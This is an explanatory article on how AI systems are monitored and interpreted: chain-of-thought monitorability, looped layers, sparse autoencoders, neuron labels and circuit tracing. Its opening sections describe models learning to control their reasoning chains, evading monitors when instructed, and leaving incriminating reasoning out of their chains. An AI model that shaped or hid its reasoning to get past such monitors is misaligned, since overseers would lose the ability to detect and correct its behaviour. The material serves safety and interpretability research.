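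OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's chain of thought can detect misbehaviour far better than looking only at its actions and outputs. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, limits this to harms that require complex reasoning, in line with METR's result. A biased loan decision may not require such reasoning, since a model can simply react to an address.

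### Falling monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

Monitoring could become less reliable if models learn to shape their chains on purpose. To measure this ability, called controllability, researchers tell a model how to write its reasoning and record how often it succeeds. For example, they may tell it to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in the chain. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports a study by OpenAI and several universities of more than 13 models, most of which scored below 10 per cent. In one failed attempt, a model detected that it had used a forbidden word, then used it four more times. At the time, OpenAI considered models' reasoning generally easy to monitor.

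GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did much better on this test. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed the instructions in 60.9 per cent of cases, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. The figure was 16.1 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra acknowledges that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. It sometimes evaded monitoring when testers instructed it to. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and concludes that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

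OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors. But the model's system card, the technical document published with it, also reports a decrease in monitorability in OpenAI's standard evaluations, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as describing the decrease as "substantial" and present at most output lengths.

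OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. This is reassuring only if the flagging system did not rely much on the chains of thought. Otherwise, a less monitorable model would receive fewer flags for the same behaviour.

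OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, and his co-authors looked for causes of the decline in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They studied controllability and how well models solve problems without a written chain of thought. They found that models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing, as do models with certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. This partly conflicts with the study from March, in which reinforcement learning reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten, so the effect probably depends on the details of training.

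Pachocki and his co-authors expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent, though they call both measures imperfect substitutes for monitorability. Inc. Russia gives one reason for caution, reporting that in some of the tests, models with more control over their chains were no better at evading monitors. It also reports that a smaller model with a long chain can sometimes match a larger one with a short chain and is easier to monitor, but the extra computation it needs is an economic obstacle.

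### Looped layers

Companies can also increase how much a model computes between written tokens. In September 2026, the news site The Information reported that Astra uses looped layers, which means it runs some of its layers several times before writing each token. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a four-layer network in which the data pass through layer 1, then through layers 2 and 3 three times, and then through layer 4. The computation is eight layers deep, although the model stores parameters for only four.

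*What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that the reported development, if real, might be the worst for AI safety so far. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Pachocki's public reply that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He added that monitorability is fragile and declining, but for reasons that don't depend on architectural changes.

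If his figure is right, looping does not make Astra a different class of model. A network that runs 32 layers twice is as deep as one that runs 64 layers once. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, the machine-learning writer Raschka discusses whether looping hides reasoning at all. He points out elsewhere that reusing layers does not by itself suppress written reasoning. A looped model may need to write fewer intermediate steps, but so may a larger ordinary model.

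Critics worry more about what could follow. Greenblatt objects that Pachocki's statement would also be true if the model's number of loops were adjustable and OpenAI had set it low for now. A looped model might need little or no extra training to use more loops, whereas making an ordinary model deeper means training a new one. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), several experts feared mainly that other companies would copy the technique and develop it further.

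Whether many loops would be worthwhile is uncertain. A research model called Huginn can use 64 loops, but a literature summary that the language model Claude Fable wrote for *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* reports that the largest published looped model uses two. More loops also require more computation per token, which leaves less for writing a longer chain of thought.

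It is also unclear what Pachocki's figure measures. One published estimate puts GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, at about 400 successive operations per token, while the method of Brown-Cohen and colleagues gives bounds of more than 11,000 for the much smaller Gemma model. The difference comes largely from what counts as one operation. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* raises another problem. A model stores numbers at each position for attention to read later. If all the loops share one store, the first loop at a new token may be able to read what the last loop computed at an earlier token. Results could then pass from late steps back to early ones without becoming text, and the depth would grow with the length of the text. Pachocki's limit rules this out only if OpenAI counted such paths.

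Even if the factor of two is correct, it may be less reassuring than it seems. The researcher Geoffrey Irving reports that the circuit complexity experts he consulted think a limit on depth guarantees little unless the limit is very low. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that looped networks can solve certain problems, such as determining whether two points in a graph are connected, with a depth that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the depth needed is c × log n for an input of length n, doubling the depth squares the length the network can handle. The proof shows what such networks can compute in principle, but training may not find these solutions.

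*Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* also measured what Astra can do without a chain of thought, using the length of task, in the time a person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. Astra's figure was about four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol and seven times that of GPT-4. This measurement and Pachocki's figure of at most twice the depth could both be right, because *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate that 1.3 times as many layers is enough to double the task length. A sevenfold increase is about 2.8 doublings, for which about 2.1 times as many layers (1.3^2.8) would be enough.

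The estimate is uncertain, and it comes from models with more layers rather than more loops. Better training could also account for part of Astra's gain. But if the estimate is even roughly right, a seemingly small change in depth can let a model do several times as much unwritten reasoning. Financial Express reports that OpenAI is also investigating monitors that read a model's activations, which could in principle detect steps that never appear in the text.

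## Do the parts of a network have meanings that people can name?

A monitor that reads activations is useful only if somebody knows what the activations stand for. This would be easiest if each neuron had one meaning, such as missed payments or addresses, but researchers found many neurons that seemed to have several unrelated meanings, and called them polysemantic. The best-known example is in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which describes a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The neuron was in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. In a small language model, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

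If cats and cars have nothing in common, the activation of a neuron that responds to both doesn't show which is in the picture. The network must then represent the difference with a combination of several neurons. Superposition explains why it might do so.

### Five features in two dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. The activations of two neurons, A and B, are two numbers, which we can draw as a point in a plane. A direction is then an arrow of length one. Only two arrows can be at right angles to each other in a plane, so only two features fit without interfering. Under superposition, a network fits in more features than it has neurons by letting the arrows overlap. For example, five arrows can be 72 degrees apart:

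| Feature | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.95 |

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in the feature's row and adds the results. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the activations are 1 and 0. The reading is then 1 for feature 1, 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) for its neighbours, features 2 and 5, and −0.81 (the cosine of 144 degrees) for features 3 and 4. If a neuron in the next layer treats every reading below 0.5 as zero, only the reading for feature 1 remains, which is correct.

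This fails when features 1 and 3 are active together. Their arrows add up to (0.19, 0.59), which gives features 1 and 3 readings of only 0.19 each. Feature 2, which is absent, gets a reading of 0.62, so the next layer would detect only feature 2.

How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. If each of the five is active on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only about one input in 1,000, but if each is active half the time, this happens on 81 per cent of inputs. *Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), showed that training can produce this arrangement. They trained tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When all the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest, whereas when each was absent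 90 per cent of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Large networks can represent many more features. In 4,096 dimensions, two directions chosen at random typically overlap by only about 0.016, so a network can hold far more than 4,096 features with little interference between any two. These small overlaps can still add up if too many features are active at once.

In the table, neuron A responds positively to features 1, 2 and 5, so superposition makes it polysemantic. But a neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* emphasises. For example, two features can lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons. Each neuron then responds to both features, although the network has no more features than neurons.

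### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to undo superposition. It takes the activations x from one place in the model, perhaps 4,096 numbers, and rewrites them as a combination of a few directions from a dictionary of perhaps 100,000. It learns these directions during training. Researchers usually call them features too, although it is an open question whether the model itself uses them.

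For each dictionary item i, the autoencoder first computes a strength,

f_i = max(0, e_i · x + b_i)

where e_i is a list of parameters as long as x, b_i is an offset, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. It then tries to rebuild x by adding up the directions d_i in proportion to their strengths, plus a constant list c:

x̂ = c + Σ_i f_i d_i

Training adjusts all these parameters to minimise the loss

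L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

averaged over many millions of activations. The squared error rewards an accurate copy of x, and the other term penalises strength, which favours copies built from few items. Each d_i must have length one. Otherwise, training could evade the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

The offset lets the autoencoder remove interference. Suppose that, of the five arrows' features, only feature 1 is active, at full strength. An autoencoder that multiplies each reading by 1.45 and subtracts 0.45 then gives feature 1 a strength of 1 and all the others 0. But the penalty makes the strengths too low. For a single feature with true strength a, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, a feature of strength 1 comes out as 0.9, and one of strength 0.1 comes out as 0. Many newer autoencoders therefore drop the penalty and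 keep only the k largest strengths.

The items in the dictionary don't come with names, so researchers usually label each one by showing a language model the passages in which it was strongest and asking what those passages have in common. They then test the label by asking a language model to use it to predict which new passages will activate the item. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied autoencoders to the network with the cat-and-car neuron and split some of its polysemantic neurons into features that were easier to name.

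A label that passes this test describes when a feature is active, but the feature may have no effect on the output. Researchers therefore also change the feature's strength. To set feature i to a value s, they add (s − f_i) × d_i to the activations and run the rest of the model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they set it to ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge, so in this case the label also predicted the feature's effect on the output.

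People can't always predict the effect of changing a feature from its label. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) describes a case in which suppressing features labelled as security risks made the model act more aggressively. Anyone who took the label to name a dangerous tendency would have expected the opposite. Such a feature may work as a warning, so that suppressing it removes a reason for caution. A label based on the passages that activate a feature can't show whether the feature encourages an action or inhibits it, because the passages may look the same in both cases. In the bank's model, a feature labelled "missed payment" could likewise raise the probability of refusal, lower it or have no effect on it.

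### Are these features the network's own parts?

Researchers can get convincing labels from a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such results to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found emotional responses in a dead fish. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to versions with random parameters. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both, then had a language model label the features and test the labels. In many settings, the random and trained models had similar label scores, and the autoencoders rebuilt their activations about equally well.

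A likely reason is that even a random network preserves information about which words are in the text. A feature that is active for the word "bank" is easy to label and predict, but it reflects the input and nothing that the network learned. The experiment shows that a high average score for labels can't distinguish a learned concept from a word in the input, but it doesn't show that features from trained models also reflect only the input. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every result with a random network and measuring how abstract the features are.

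The features also depend on chance. Training an autoencoder starts from random parameters, and if the features were the network's own parts, two starting points should lead to roughly the same dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, using the same data but different starting points. Only about 30 per cent of the features appeared in both dictionaries. Autoencoders with the penalty λ varied less between starting points than those that keep the k largest strengths. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a list of what the model uses. Features that turn up from every starting point still have better support than those that turn up only once, so the result doesn't discredit every feature.

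There may also be no complete list of features to find. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions the assumption that a large enough list would describe the network's whole computation. Larger dictionaries often replace one feature with several narrower ones, so that "car" becomes "sports car", "taxi" and "car interior". All of these may be reasonable descriptions, just as a map can show either countries or provinces, and the training loss doesn't make any one level of detail the right one.

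Every autoencoder also leaves out part of the activations. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they ran GPT-4 with the rebuilt activations in place of the originals, its predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. Engels and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) that a weighted sum of the original activations can predict about half of the missing part, so it isn't just noise. An inspector who finds no feature for the customer's address in the dictionary can't conclude that the model ignored the address, because it may be in the part the autoencoder left out.

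### The comparison with simple probes

Features could still be useful if they made hidden properties easier to detect. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025) by trying to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that were not in the training examples, such as attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. If the features were the model's real concepts, a classifier built from a few of them should not depend on accidental patterns in the training examples and should be more accurate on new ones.

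The researchers compared such classifiers with an ordinary probe that used all the activations. The probe was almost perfect, even on the new kinds of request. No single feature fitted the training examples well. A classifier with about 20 features fitted them but performed clearly worse than the probe on the new requests. Autoencoders trained on conversations closed about half the gap. The team decided to give sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

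Kantamneni and colleagues ran a broader comparison, on 113 datasets, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They also tested conditions where they expected features to help, such as training data with very few examples or wrong labels. Features performed better than standard methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods gave no consistent improvement.

Both comparisons favour probes because the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had examples of it. An inspector who suspects that the bank's model uses addresses can collect applications from two districts and train a probe. Without a suspicion, the inspector can't train a probe but can still browse a dictionary for features that are unexpectedly active in refusals. Peng and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts and not for acting on known ones.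 Such discoveries are hypotheses that still need testing. A method's success at detecting a concept is also little evidence that it has found a part of the model, since nobody claims that the winning probe's weighted sum is a component.

### The case for ordinary neurons

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because neurons seemed impossible to interpret. Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who had helped establish that view, withdrew it in October 2026. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis, argues that the early evidence for superposition was misread and that most neurons have meanings people can name. He now works at Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability.

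He began with the cat-and-car neuron, which he now believes detects a V shape, found in both the pointed face of a cat and the front of a car seen at an angle. Earlier researchers had considered whether the neuron responds to something cats and cars share, such as sleekness. *What are polysemantic neurons* reports that other sleek things, like snakes and ferrets, didn't activate it. The V shape does better on the same test. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to the face of a dobermann or the shell of a snail. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the nose of a bullet train and reports that round shapes inhibit the neuron. It also reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and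 that the V shape is what connects them.

Cammarata proposes "recursive generalisation" in place of arbitrary packing. As training continues, he suggests, a neuron starts responding to things related to what it already detects, and then to things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the neuron was mixing unrelated things. The blog thezvi quotes another case from the essay, in which a neuron fired on "pr" and also on strings of apparently random characters in web addresses. The strings were Base64-encoded text, and when Cammarata decoded them, he found words with "pr".

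His evidence about lack of space comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret. He kept the model size and training data the same but added newer architectural changes developed to help deep layers learn, and 99 to 100 per cent of the last-layer neurons were then easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small ones, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in the large ones, separate neurons responded to specific kinds. If a shortage of neurons made them hard to interpret, the small versions should have had neurons that each responded to unrelated things, but he reports that they didn't. This is strong evidence against one explanation of one network, but it depends on his judgement of what counts as easy to interpret, and it doesn't show that a language model behaves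 the same way.

Even if he is right about neurons, superposition may remain elsewhere. GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons, which add their results to lists of only 1,600 numbers. Lists of that length allow at most 1,600 directions that are all at right angles to each other. Unless nearly all the neurons reuse the same directions, their contributions must overlap, as the five arrows do. This interference affects a probe or autoencoder applied to the lists, but not a researcher who examines the neurons one by one.

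### What the 90 per cent counts

Cammarata reports that in a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" had one main job, often with small related branches. About 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood.

A pole is each sign of a neuron's activation, as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, defines it. In many current language models, a neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, g and u, and its activation is

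a = u × g / (1 + e^(−g))

When g is strongly negative, the fraction is close to zero and the neuron does almost nothing, so g acts as a gate. When g is positive, a has the same sign as u. The neuron then adds a × w to the token's list, where w is a fixed list of parameters. A positive activation therefore adds a multiple of w and a negative one subtracts it, and the two can occur in quite different texts. This means a neuron can have two functions, one at each pole. If 90 per cent of poles were clean, and the two poles of a neuron were independent, both would be clean in only 81 per cent of neurons.

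The essay contrasts the 90 per cent with about 1.7 per cent in 2023, from a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI. As thezvi points out, the two figures aren't directly comparable. In the earlier project, GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron in GPT-2 XL, then used it to predict the neuron's activation at every token. The 1.7 per cent are the 5,203 neurons for which predicted and actual activations had a correlation above 0.7, so the description accounted for at least about half of the variation. A neuron could fail because it had several meanings, because GPT-4 described it poorly, or because GPT-4 predicted badly from a good description. The 2026 audit used a newer model and better tools, counted poles instead of neurons, and tested whether the main activations had one job. A neuron can pass that test even if nobody can predict its activation at every token.

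Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL, the same model that gave the earlier figure of 1.7 per cent. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. Because the model is the same, most of the rise comes from better tools and a different standard, not from newer models being easier to interpret. The figures don't show how much the tools and the standard each contributed.

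Cammarata says that the share depends on how weak an activation must be before the auditor ignores it, and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which an auditor could count as one subject or three. In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, counting only strong activations, he puts the share without arbitrary mixtures nearer 97 per cent. He considers the exact number unimportant and says he included one because early readers wanted it.

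### Replies and later tests

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks the essay is too loose in how it defines a neuron with a single meaning, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. This is a strong objection, because a person who thinks long enough can find something in common between almost any two things. A proposed meaning is credible if it predicts what else will activate the neuron, as the V shape did with pool tables.

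Chris Potts of Stanford University dismissed the essay as little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. He said this before 10 November, when the technical paper that Cammarata had promised came out. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a different model from the one in the audit. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts.

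Research agents, which are language models that run experiments, wrote a short description of each neuron's behaviour. Given a description, a language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since a vague description such as "American politics" would rule out most random text. It is also weak evidence that the descriptions work for neurons that rarely fire. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the language model is wrong 5 per cent of the time, whether or not a passage activates the neuron. Out of 100,000 passages, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so only about 2 per cent of the flagged passages would activate the neuron.

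Tigges and colleagues ran a harder test, similar to the one from 2023. They switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with values that a language model predicted from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that replacing those activations could at best repair. The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. Both results are good evidence that the descriptions capture something real about strong activations.

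The paper is more cautious than the essay about how many meanings a neuron has. It finds that most neurons have either one kind of role or one that far outweighs the rest, but that some are genuinely polysemantic. It also groups activations mainly by what the neuron does in the computation, and gives less weight to similarity between the texts.

That choice can change how many neurons count as polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the word "John" more likely, both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic by its inputs, because the two texts are unrelated, but its output has a single meaning. When Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by what they contribute to the output, they found that neurons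 added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled. This supports Cammarata against the idea of arbitrary packing. It is less useful to someone inspecting the model, because knowing that a neuron adds "John" doesn't explain why the model was about to write it.

Neurons have some of the same practical limits as autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to detect harmful text without training examples. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on examples. Neurons worked about as well as trained methods for changing a model's behaviour.

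Nanda also worries that people may understand part of what a neuron does and still be unable to guarantee a complete picture, Hindustan Times reports. Better labels would not remove this objection. In his deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world whenever it fires together with a neuron for socks. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, according to *Media Monitor*. This need not contradict the 90 per cent, because a neuron can have a correct name even if nobody knows how the earlier layers compute its activation or what the later layers do with it.

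Weak activations could have unexplained effects. To test how much they matter, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the experts to zero for each token. The model's loss, its average code length per token, rose by 2.9 per cent. Their descriptions therefore focus on the activations that have most of the influence, though a few answers could have changed a lot even though the average rise was small.

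This result covered one model and left out an expert that is always active. inneratom-ai calculates that including this expert raises the share of active neurons kept by the same rule from 7.8 to about 18 per cent. The post also reports how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. The post doesn't test whether the neurons have clear meanings. inneratom-ai plans a separate study of the 90 per cent claim.

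Even if every one of those 286,000 neurons had a correct label, reading the labels for a single token at one per second would take about 79 hours. The labels would cover nearly everything the model was computing at that token, but most of them might have nothing to do with why it wrote "refuse" instead of "approve". A much shorter list may be enough to explain that choice. inneratom-ai credits work from Transluce in November 2025, which showed that circuits built from neurons can be both sparse and faithful.

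## Can the steps behind a single answer be traced?

A circuit is a set of connected internal parts that researchers claim carry out a particular behaviour. To find one for the bank's refusal, they have to work out which parts made "refuse" more likely than "approve" and how those parts affected one another.

### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether an answer depends on a particular part of the network. Researchers copy that part's activation from a run on one input into a run on another, then let the network finish computing as usual. If the answer moves towards the one from the first run, the part carries information that differs between the inputs and affects the answer.

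For example, suppose one loan application mentions a missed payment and another is identical except that the customer paid on time. Let D be the score for "refuse" minus the score for "approve", and suppose D is 2 for the first application and −1 for the second. If copying one component's activation from the first run into the second raises D from −1 to 0.5, that component restores

(0.5 − (−1)) / (2 − (−1)) = 0.5

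or half of the difference that the missed payment makes. The test only finds parts that react to whatever differs between the two inputs. Both applications here give the same address, so comparing them can't reveal whether the model uses addresses.

### A circuit for choosing between two names

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used patching to study how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, chooses between two names at the end of a sentence. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, the right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 such sentences. The average gap between the scores was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

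GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. Each head computes its own attention weights and moves its own information between positions. To find the heads that mattered, the researchers patched in activations from sentences with three unrelated names, none repeated. They started with the heads that directly affected the scores and worked backwards to the heads that influenced those.

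The circuit works in three main steps. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" and pass on its position. At the last word, other heads pick up this information and steer attention away from "John". The heads that write the answer, called name movers, then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

The full circuit has 26 heads and uses 1.1 per cent of all pairings of a head with a position in the sentence. To test it, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of all other heads with averages from the sentences with unrelated names. The circuit kept 87 per cent of the gap between the scores. But the 26 heads didn't do this alone, because the researchers left all the neurons running normally. When the researchers knocked out the neurons in every layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task.

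Knocking out all the name movers lowered the gap by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over. Wang and colleagues added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. Even so, a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, so the model must have had other ways of doing the task. Researchers still use the task as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used it partly because the model gets some of the sentences right and others wrong.

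### How an attribution graph works

Attention heads are large units that can do many unrelated things. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that traces an answer through features instead. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contributed to one output token, with arrows that show how strongly each feature contributed to others.

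The researchers first train a replacement for the model's neurons. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations at one place, whereas this replacement, a cross-layer transcoder, imitates a step of the computation. It reads the list of numbers that enters a layer's neurons and predicts what the neurons will output. Each feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones:

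a^ℓ = J(E^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} D^{k→ℓ} a^k

Here x^ℓ is the list at layer ℓ, and E^ℓ and D^{k→ℓ} are tables of parameters. The function J sets every value below a threshold to zero, and the results are the feature strengths a^ℓ. The prediction ŷ^ℓ is the sum of the contributions from features at layer ℓ and earlier layers. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises active features.

For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest replacement had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token on average. Its predictions had a normalised error of 21.7 per cent. Ameisen and colleagues also replaced all the neurons in a smaller, 18-layer test model with features and ran it. The resulting model predicted the same next token as the original in about half of the test cases, which excluded tokens that were easy for the original to predict.

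The researchers therefore build a corrected copy of the model for each prompt they want to explain. They run the original model, save its attention weights, and hold them fixed in the copy. They also record the difference between what each layer's neurons output and what the features predicted, and add it back as an error term. The copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This would happen however bad the features were, so it isn't evidence that the copy works the same way as the original.

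Fixing the attention weights makes it possible to divide up the credit. Normally, a feature can affect a later feature both through the information it supplies and by changing where the model attends. Once the attention weights and the model's internal scaling factors are fixed, contributions simply add up. The contribution of feature s to a later feature t is

A_{s→t} = a_s × w_{s→t}

where a_s is the strength of s and w_{s→t} is the weight of the connection on this prompt. Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" receives 2.0 from a "Texas" feature, 1.5 from a feature for naming a capital and 0.5 from error terms. "Texas" then supplies half of its input.

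Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph. They convert the contributions to each node into shares, ignoring whether each contribution is positive or negative, and multiply the shares along every path to the output. If "Dallas" supplies 60 per cent of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies 50 per cent of the input to "Austin", that path has a strength of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. If a table A holds the shares for single arrows, A² holds the totals for paths of two arrows, and the sum A + A² + A³ + … covers paths of every length. Removing the least influential nodes typically makes the graph ten times smaller, but the smaller graph explains about 20 per cent less of the behaviour. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

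The graph describes the copy, so it provides only hypotheses about the original model. To test them, the researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts. The method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees some of the predicted effects on features, so those effects are weak evidence. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

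Ameisen and colleagues also compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of switching off the earlier feature in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72. The graphs predicted effects reasonably well a few layers after a change, but much worse many layers later.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by using a memorised link between the two cities, or by first identifying the state as Texas and then retrieving its capital.

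Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that the model uses both a two-step route and a shortcut. In their graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas features and these capital features together activate features that promote "Austin". The shortcut appears as direct arrows from Dallas to Austin.

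When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened but the capital-naming features stayed largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the capital-naming features instead, the model no longer answered with a capital.

The researchers then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is a form of activation patching, and it is good evidence for the intermediate step, because swapping the state features would not have produced California's capital if the model had relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin. The experiment doesn't show how much that link normally contributes, because the researchers had to override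 the Texas features. Some swaps involving places other than US states needed a stronger change to work.

### Adding 36 and 59

The same model can add 36 and 59 without writing any intermediate steps. In its graph, one path estimates the size of the sum while a parallel path works out its last digit. In the first path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. In the second, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to features for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the correct answer.

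When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit was what adding 9 to 9 would give. But suppressing the features for the final 9 produced 91, although adding 6 to 6 would give a last digit of 2. The experiment supports the claim that the paths are separate more strongly than it supports any exact account of how the model combines the digits.

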